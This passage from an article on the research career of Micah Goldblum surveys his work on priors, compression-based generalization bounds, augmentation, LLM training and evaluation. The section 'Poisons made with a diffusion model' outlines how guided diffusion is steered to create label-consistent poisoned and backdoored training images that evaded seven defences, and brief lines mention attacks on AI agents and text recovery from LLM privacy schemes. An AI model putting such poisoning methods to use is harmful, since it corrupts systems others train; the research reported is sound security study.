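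Some newer work emphasizes the prior more than the score. Aki Vehtari (2026), in *To select or not to select?*, summarizes a preprint he wrote with Anna Elisabeth Riha and three others. They found that selecting a model can be unnecessary, or even make predictions worse, when data are limited, and that the need for a simpler model can depend on the prior. The nine-frequency model with its corrected prior is a small example of this.

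### A pretrained network as a prior

Most Bayesian neural networks have a prior that only makes small weights more probable than large ones. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, got a more informative one from pretraining. Normally a network pretrained on one task just provides the starting weights for the next. The group instead continued the pretraining for a while, recorded how the weights moved, and summarized them as a bell-shaped distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. They widened it by a factor $\lambda$, because the new task differs from the old one, and used it as the prior for the pretrained weights. Leaving out constants, the loss on the new task becomes:

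$$-\log p(D\mid w)+\frac{1}{2\lambda}(w-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(w-\mu)$$

The added term is small for changes in directions where the old task constrained the weights little, and large elsewhere. In tests on four image classification tasks, averaging ten networks drawn from the posterior generally worked best, followed by a single network trained with the new loss, and then by standard pretraining. The advantage was largest with a moderate amount of data. The gains were small when the task was to label every pixel of an image. On the PASCAL VOC dataset, a ResNet-50's score rose from 73.2 to 74.2. Running ten networks takes ten times as much computation, though the single network takes no more than usual.

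### Guarantees from compression

The next paper used priors to prove a **generalization bound**, a mathematical guarantee on a model's error on data it wasn't trained on. A bound is vacuous if it is no better than guessing. The simplest kind depends on the length of the shortest description of the trained network.

Consider a single network, fixed before anyone sees the data. The chance that its error on $n$ random training examples is more than $g$ below its true error is at most $e^{-2ng^2}$. But training picks one network out of many, and the pick might just be lucky. If the description takes $K$ bits, there are at most $2^K$ candidates, so the chance that any of them is that lucky is at most $2^K e^{-2ng^2}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $d$ and solving for $g$ gives a bound that holds with probability at least $1-d$:

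$$\text{error on new data}\ \le\ \text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/d)}{2n}}$$

With 50,000 examples and $d=0.05$, a 2,000-bit description adds 0.12 to the training error. A 200,000-bit description adds 1.18, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. Networks have millions of weights, so they must be compressed for the bound to be useful.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) had already produced a guarantee for ImageNet this way, though it described its bounds as "far from tight". It estimated that a sharp bound would need a network about a tenth the size, around 30 KiB. By the formula above, a 30 KiB network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs would add about 0.26 to the bound.

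Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, a paper that Goldblum and Wilson co-wrote, compressed networks further by training far fewer numbers:

$$w=w_0+Pv$$

The starting weights $w_0$ and the random matrix $P$ stay fixed, and training adjusts only the short list $v$. Each entry of $v$ must then take one of a few values, which are also set during training. A code uses fewer bits for the more common values. Suppose $v$ has 1,000 entries, four allowed values and an average of 1.5 bits per entry. The entries take about 1,500 bits and the code's own tables about 100 more, which by the simple formula would add 0.11 to the training error. A harder task needs a longer $v$, so the method searches for the length that gives the best total.

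The prior in this paper gives a network a probability of about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its **Kolmogorov complexity**, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Nobody can compute that length in general, but any compressed file gives an upper limit on it, and an upper limit is enough for a valid bound. With a somewhat tighter theorem than the one above, the guaranteed maximum error rates were:

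| Dataset | Random guessing | Best earlier bound | Lotfi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 90% | 21.7% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 90.0% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% |

The CIFAR-10 figure is a big improvement, but ordinary networks misclassify only about 5% of those images, as they did in Goldblum's Maryland experiments. On ImageNet, the guaranteed accuracy is barely better than guessing.

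The group could get much lower bounds, 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% on ImageNet, by using part of the training data to choose the prior. They argued that these bounds explain less, because training a network on the first part of the data and testing it on the rest gives a guarantee about as good, so the bound adds nothing to an ordinary test. The conditional marginal likelihood also uses early data to form a prior, but it is meant to predict which network will do well, and an ordinary test is adequate for that.

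The bounds that used no data for the prior were consistent with some known facts about networks. They improved when a network had been pretrained on another task and got worse when the group shuffled the pixels in the images. But they apply to the compressed network, which is usually less accurate than the original. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledged in the marginal likelihood paper that compression improves the bounds but makes the predictions worse, and that adding weights usually does the opposite. The bounds also don't explain why training finds networks with short descriptions.

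In 2024 Goldblum, Lotfi, Wilson and others extended the method to language models. In their ICML paper, they counted each document as one example, because the words within a document depend on each other. This limits how large the model can be. By the formula, a model with 70 billion weights at 2 bits each, or 140 billion bits in all, would need about 190 billion documents to bring the added term down to 0.5. No training set has that many documents, but some have more than a trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model predicts. In a second paper, at NeurIPS, the group proved a bound that uses the number of tokens instead, despite their dependence, and obtained a non-vacuous guarantee for Meta's LLaMA2-70B. This guarantee is narrower. It covers a fresh draw of the next token after passages in the training data, but not the model's performance on new documents or whether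 what it writes is true.

### The no free lunch argument

Compression works on these networks only because the data have structure. Goldblum and Wilson generalized this point with Marc Finzi and Keefer Rowan in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), which appeared at ICML in 2024. They argue against a common reading of the no free lunch theorems, that no general-purpose learner can exist and each kind of problem needs its own learner.

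The theorems average over every possible way of labelling the data. Two new photographs, each of a cat or a dog, have four possible pairs of labels. Whatever a classifier answers, it gets both right for one pair, one right for two pairs and neither right for the last. Its average accuracy is therefore half, the same as tossing a coin, however much it has been trained.

The paper argues that almost none of those labellings resemble real problems. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to label 1,000 photographs as cats or dogs. Because short programs are scarce, fewer than one labelling in a million can be produced by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the plain list of labels. The rest have almost no pattern for a learner to find. Real labels are usually far simpler, so a learner that prefers simple answers can do well on a wide range of real problems. The paper argues that neural networks have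 inductive biases of this kind.

The first half of the argument is strong. A short program that reproduces the labels from the photographs proves that the labels are simple, and a compressed network that classifies well makes up most of such a program. Using a network as evidence isn't circular, because the program proves this no matter how someone found it.

The second half is harder to establish, partly because simplicity depends on the programming language. In a talk on Bayesian model choice, Vincent Fortuin (2026) claimed that simplicity has no practical universal definition and is always relative to a prior belief or a system of representation. Changing the programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which makes no difference with unlimited data but may matter for a real dataset.

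The shuffled pixels suggest that networks also have a more specific preference. If every CIFAR-10 image gets the same shuffle, a program can undo it with about 8,800 extra bits, roughly a third of the size of one uncompressed image. Shuffling therefore barely changes the dataset's Kolmogorov complexity, but Lotfi and colleagues found that it weakened the guarantee. Convolutional networks work on small patches of neighbouring pixels, so they benefit from images in which nearby pixels are related. A general preference for short programs wouldn't explain the weaker guarantee. The result fits the paper's more modest claim that the biases of neural networks suit the problems people want to solve.

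## Shared coauthors, students and joint work up to 2026

Goldblum kept working with Goldstein throughout his years at New York University. In 2022 and 2023, when his first papers with Wilson came out, he published 28 papers with Goldstein, twice as many as in the two years before.

### The publication count

Goldblum's CV of September 2025 lists 70 publications, apart from four preprints:

| Year | All papers | With Goldstein | With Wilson | With both | With neither |
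|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 17 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 19 | 15 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 2025 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 70 | 50 | 17 | 4 | 7 |

The four papers with both men also count in the separate columns for Goldstein and Wilson.

Papers are counted here by publication date, but the work was often much older. The survey of poisoning went online in 2020 and *Sleeper Agent* in 2021, but both count for 2022. Some of that year's 13 papers with Goldstein therefore date from Goldblum's time at Maryland. Publication delay is less likely to explain the 15 from 2023, since he left Maryland in 2021.

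ML Anthology's *Goldblum, Micah* page has 93 entries, mainly because it includes workshop papers, some of them twice.

### What the two groups did together

Two of the four joint papers are about tabular data and two are about images. None involves an attacker. The paper that draws most on both groups, *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022), is about data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, such as crops and mirror images. It measures the benefit of augmentation as an equivalent number of extra photographs.

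They trained networks with and without augmentation on subsets of CINIC-10, a dataset of about 200,000 images that closely resembles CIFAR-10. For each kind of augmentation they fitted a curve to the accuracy on new images:

$$f(x)=ax^{-c}+b$$

Here $x$ is the number of original training images. As $x$ grows, the first term shrinks and the accuracy levels off at $b$. The value of an augmentation is then:

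$$v(x)=f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(x)\big)-x$$

$f_{\text{aug}}$ is the curve with augmentation and $f_{\text{ref}}$ the curve without it. The inverse of $f_{\text{ref}}$ gives the number of unaltered images that would produce the same accuracy. For example, if a network trained on 10,000 images with random flips does as well as one trained on 15,000 images without them, the flips are worth 5,000 extra images.

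TrivialAug, a strong augmentation method that adds a random choice from 14 alterations to the usual flips and crops, helped a network trained on 50,000 images about as much as 100,000 extra images would have. The benefit shrank quickly as the training set grew, because many of the altered images look unlike real ones. Flips alone helped less at first but kept helping up to about 350,000 images. The 350,000 figure is less certain because the group had to extrapolate well beyond the size of the dataset.

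Augmentation helped even more when the test images differed from the training images. On corrupted photographs, the stronger augmentation methods helped more than adding any number of ordinary training photographs.

Symmetry seems to explain only part of why augmentation helps. A network that trains on both an image and its mirror image learns to ignore the difference. If that were the whole benefit, a network designed to give the same answer for both would do as well without augmentation. Geiping and Goldblum's group tried three such designs. An ordinary network trained with random flips beat them on small and medium training sets, and they caught up only on large ones. In another test, the networks had to recognize rotated copies of ten pictures. Cropping greatly improved accuracy, even though it creates images that no rotation could produce.

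The group attributes the extra benefit to random alterations keeping the training steps noisy, which leads the network to flatter regions of the loss. To measure flatness, they moved the trained weights in random directions and recorded the distance at which the loss reached 1.0. Networks whose training was noisier in its later stages ended up in flatter regions. This is only a correlation, but it fits the Maryland finding that a penalty favouring flat regions can replace the noise of small batches. The flatness measure came from an earlier Maryland paper by Goldblum, Goldstein and others, and networks with built-in symmetries were a speciality of Wilson's group.

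The other joint paper on images, *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023), compared popular backbones in more than 1,500 training runs, on tasks from classifying X-rays to finding objects in street scenes. A backbone is a network, usually pretrained, that supplies a description of an image to a smaller network built for a particular task. The three best overall were ConvNeXt and SwinV2, both trained on labelled images, and CLIP, trained on images with captions. When the datasets were about the same size, backbones trained without labels did better than those trained with them, so the labelled ones seem to have ranked higher mostly because they had more data. The group left out nearly all the larger networks, so the ranking is for people with limited computing power, and it covers only models available in 2023.

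### Poisons made with a diffusion model

Wilson also coauthored a paper about attacks, *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), which was meant to improve Witches' Brew and *Sleeper Agent*. It appeared at an ICML workshop, so it isn't among the 70.

Both of the older attacks make faint changes to real photographs, and some photographs are much better starting points than others. With only 25 poisoned images, *Sleeper Agent* succeeded just over 10% of the time. But someone who posts pictures online for others to scrape has no need to start from a real photograph. Souri and Goldblum's group generated the starting pictures with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. At each step the model estimates the noise that remains and removes some of it. The group altered this estimate, which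 in simplified form becomes:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\nabla_{x_t}\big[s_1\,\ell_{\text{class}}(\hat x_0)+s_2\,\ell_{\text{poison}}(\hat x_0)\big]$$

$x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise, and $\hat x_0$ is its current estimate of the finished picture. The loss $\ell_{\text{class}}$ is low when a classifier recognizes the picture as, say, a dog. The loss $\ell_{\text{poison}}$ is low when training on the picture would move a network's weights in the direction the attacker wants. Removing the altered noise estimate pushes the picture towards low values of both losses. The strength $s_2$ has to be very small, or the dog may start to turn into whatever the attacker wants the network to confuse it with, which would make its label wrong.

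The group then ran the older attacks on these pictures and kept the most effective results. The new poisons succeeded far more often than the old ones, even with fewer images and fainter changes. They also got past all seven defences the group tried. Human viewers in a study found that the labels still matched the pictures.

Goldblum and Wilson were the only authors from New York University. Most of the other eight were from Goldstein's group or had worked with it before. The steering method came from an earlier paper by Goldblum, Goldstein and others. This paper looks like a continuation of the Maryland work that Wilson joined, and is weak evidence that Wilson's group had taken up security.

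### The 2023 survey of opinions

Goldblum and Goldstein also edited a collection of interviews, with Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and Richard Baraniuk of Rice. Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, put six questions to seven researchers, including Wilson:

- What important problems are researchers neglecting?
- Why has there been so little progress in understanding deep learning, and would a theory be useful?
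- Will deep learning ever be interpretable?
- Is the field outgrowing academic benchmarks?
- Are transformers, the networks behind most language models, the way forward?
- "Are academics screwed?"

Goldstein was an editor and gave no answers, while Wilson answered all six questions. On the first question, Wilson wanted more work on systems that could discover new scientific theories. On the second, he rejected the premise and wrote, "The real crisis is a failure to acknowledge progress." He argued that older and simpler models also show most of the supposedly mysterious behaviour of neural networks.

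Wilson cited six of Goldblum's works in his answers, some from each group. He used the Maryland paper on training with all the data at once to argue that randomness in training has only a limited role in generalization. He cited the New York paper on compression as an example of informative guarantees.

Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon took nearly the opposite view, writing that theory had not caught up even with the deep learning of 2014, at least not enough to guide practitioners. They disagreed partly because Wilson was asking whether researchers can explain what networks do, while Lipton was asking whether theory helps anyone build them. The compression bounds are a poor example of progress by Lipton's standard, because on ImageNet they guarantee accuracy little better than guessing.

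### The coauthors

Nine people account for much of the work. The counts again come from the 70 publications, and a paper with both Goldstein and Wilson counts in both columns:

| Coauthor | Papers with Goldblum | Also with Goldstein | Also with Wilson | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas Geiping | 24 | 24 | 2 | Small-batch noise, augmentation, privacy |
| Liam Fowl | 11 | 11 | 0 | Robustness, poisoning, privacy |
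| Avi Schwarzschild | 11 | 11 | 1 | Poisoning tests, tests of theory |
| Gowthami Somepalli | 9 | 9 | 3 | Copying by image generators |
| Valeriia Cherepanova | 8 | 7 | 2 | Facial recognition, tables of data |
| Marc Finzi | 7 | 0 | 7 | Generalization bounds, no free lunch |
| Sanae Lotfi | 5 | 0 | 5 | Marginal likelihood, bounds |
| Hossein Souri | 5 | 4 | 2 | *Sleeper Agent*, backbones |
| Ravid Shwartz-Ziv | 4 | 2 | 3 | Pretrained priors, unbalanced data |

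Geiping wrote more papers with Goldblum than Wilson did. The two groups stayed largely separate. Lotfi and Finzi, who worked on the bounds, never appear with Goldstein in the 70 papers. Fowl never appears with Wilson in the 70 papers, although both were on the 2024 workshop paper about poisons. Souri and Shwartz-Ziv worked with both groups, and both were on the paper about pretrained priors.

Geiping was a postdoctoral researcher in Goldstein's group and by 2024 was on the faculty of the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, both in Tübingen. Schwarzschild finished a PhD under Goldstein in 2023 and was a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon in May 2024. Cherepanova also finished under Goldstein in 2023 and was working on the safety and security of language models at Amazon in February 2025. The University of Maryland's old page for the group still lists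 Somepalli as a student, but Somepalli's CV, *Gowthami CV*, lists a job building image generators at Adobe since 2025.

Lotfi and Finzi both came from Wilson's group. In July 2026, the group's New York University page listed Lotfi as a scientist at Meta and Finzi as one at OpenAI. Shwartz-Ziv was also at New York University, but the page didn't list him. Souri belonged to neither Wilson's group nor Goldstein's. He was at Johns Hopkins and was still affiliated with it in 2024. Rama Chellappa, also at Johns Hopkins, co-wrote three of Souri's papers with Goldblum and probably supervised Souri.

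Goldblum coauthored much of the research in Fowl's dissertation but was not one of his advisers. In *Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning* (2022), Fowl credits his two advisers, Czaja with introducing him to machine learning and Goldstein with helping to direct his projects. He thanks Goldblum among 19 collaborators for help and advice. Goldblum was a coauthor of the papers behind three of the four main chapters, one on poisoning and two on stealing private data from systems that train on users' own devices. The other chapter is about Witches' Brew, which Goldblum did not coauthor.

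Goldblum's role became more senior from 2023. In machine learning, the last author usually led or supervised the project. Goldblum was not last author on any of the 31 papers from 2020 to 2022, but he was on three from 2023, including both joint papers on tabular data. He was still a postdoctoral researcher then, so he was probably directing projects without being anyone's formal adviser.

### Since the move to Columbia

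Most of Goldblum's published work with Goldstein since July 2024 is about evaluating and training large models. Goldblum describes LiveBench on his *publications* page, a test for language models published at the ICLR conference in 2025. Test questions lose their value once models have trained on them, so LiveBench takes questions from recent mathematics competitions, news articles and research papers, and adds new ones every month. It marks answers automatically against known correct ones. At publication, the best models scored below 65%. Goldblum's CV has "contamination-free" for the test, but the published title has "Contamination-Limited", which is more accurate because anyone can train on a question after its release.

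*Style Outweighs Substance* (2025), which Goldblum wrote without Goldstein or Wilson, supports the decision not to use other language models as judges. He and his coauthors found that such judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following, and that the judges weighted style more heavily than factual accuracy.

Gemstones, also from 2025, is about scaling laws, the formulas that developers use to decide how large a model to train and on how much data. Researchers usually fit these formulas to a narrow family of models. Goldblum, Goldstein and six others trained models of many different shapes, with up to 2 billion weights, and released more than 4,000 copies saved at various stages of training. They found that the model size and amount of data calculated from a scaling law can change greatly depending on how the experiment is designed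 and which models are used to fit the formula.

The published work with Wilson since the move is narrower, but it returns to batch size, the subject of the 2021 Maryland paper. Developers commonly believe that language models train unstably on small batches, so when their hardware can't hold a large batch, they add up the gradients from several small ones before changing the weights. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues argued in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) that this practice is usually wasteful.

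Their explanation involves Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales each step using a running average of past squared gradients. At every step Adam multiplies the old average by a number $\beta_2$, so the influence of any one gradient has a half-life of $\ln(1/2)/\ln\beta_2$ steps. With $\beta_2=0.95$, the half-life is about 13.5 steps, or about 6,900 passages of text if each batch has 512 passages. With one passage per batch and the same $\beta_2$, it is only about 13.5 passages, which makes the average much noisier.

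Goldblum and his coauthors instead kept the half-life fixed in tokens. When the batch shrinks by a factor of $k$, the rule becomes:

$$\beta_2^{\text{new}}=\beta_2^{1/k}$$

For $k=512$ this gives about 0.9999. With this change, training was stable even with one passage per batch. Small batches were less sensitive to the other settings and did at least as well as large ones for the same amount of computation. Training even worked with plain stochastic gradient descent, which saves memory because it keeps no running averages. The group still recommends adding up gradients when training is spread over several devices, each with its own copy of the model.

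In 2025, small batches had a bad reputation partly because developers had kept settings that suited large ones. This result complements the Maryland one from 2021, in which training on all the images at once did badly until Geiping and Goldblum changed settings that suited small batches.

Goldblum also kept working on security after the move. In *Hidden No More* (2025), he and five coauthors, again without Goldstein or Wilson, studied privacy schemes proposed for services that run a language model on a customer's behalf. These schemes give the service only the model's internal numbers, not the customer's text. The group recovered the text from those numbers almost perfectly, even after a scheme had shuffled them or added noise. They proposed a defence that divides the text among several computers so that none can reconstruct it alone. A 2025 preprint with Goldstein describes simple attacks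 on commercial AI agents. At the 2024 NeurIPS conference, Goldblum helped organize two workshops, one on attacking generative AI and one on scientific methods for understanding neural networks.

ML Anthology's list, which runs to July 2026, has two papers from that year, both with Goldstein. Zebra-CoT is a dataset of reasoning that mixes pictures with text. The other paper is about how to identify inactive attention heads in a language model. Attention heads are components that draw information from other parts of the text.

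Goldblum now also has students at Columbia. Lin (2025) announced in *Columbia* that they were starting a computer science PhD there, working with Goldblum and Aleksander Hołyński. Martin Marek, the first author of the small-batch paper, is a PhD student in Wilson's group.
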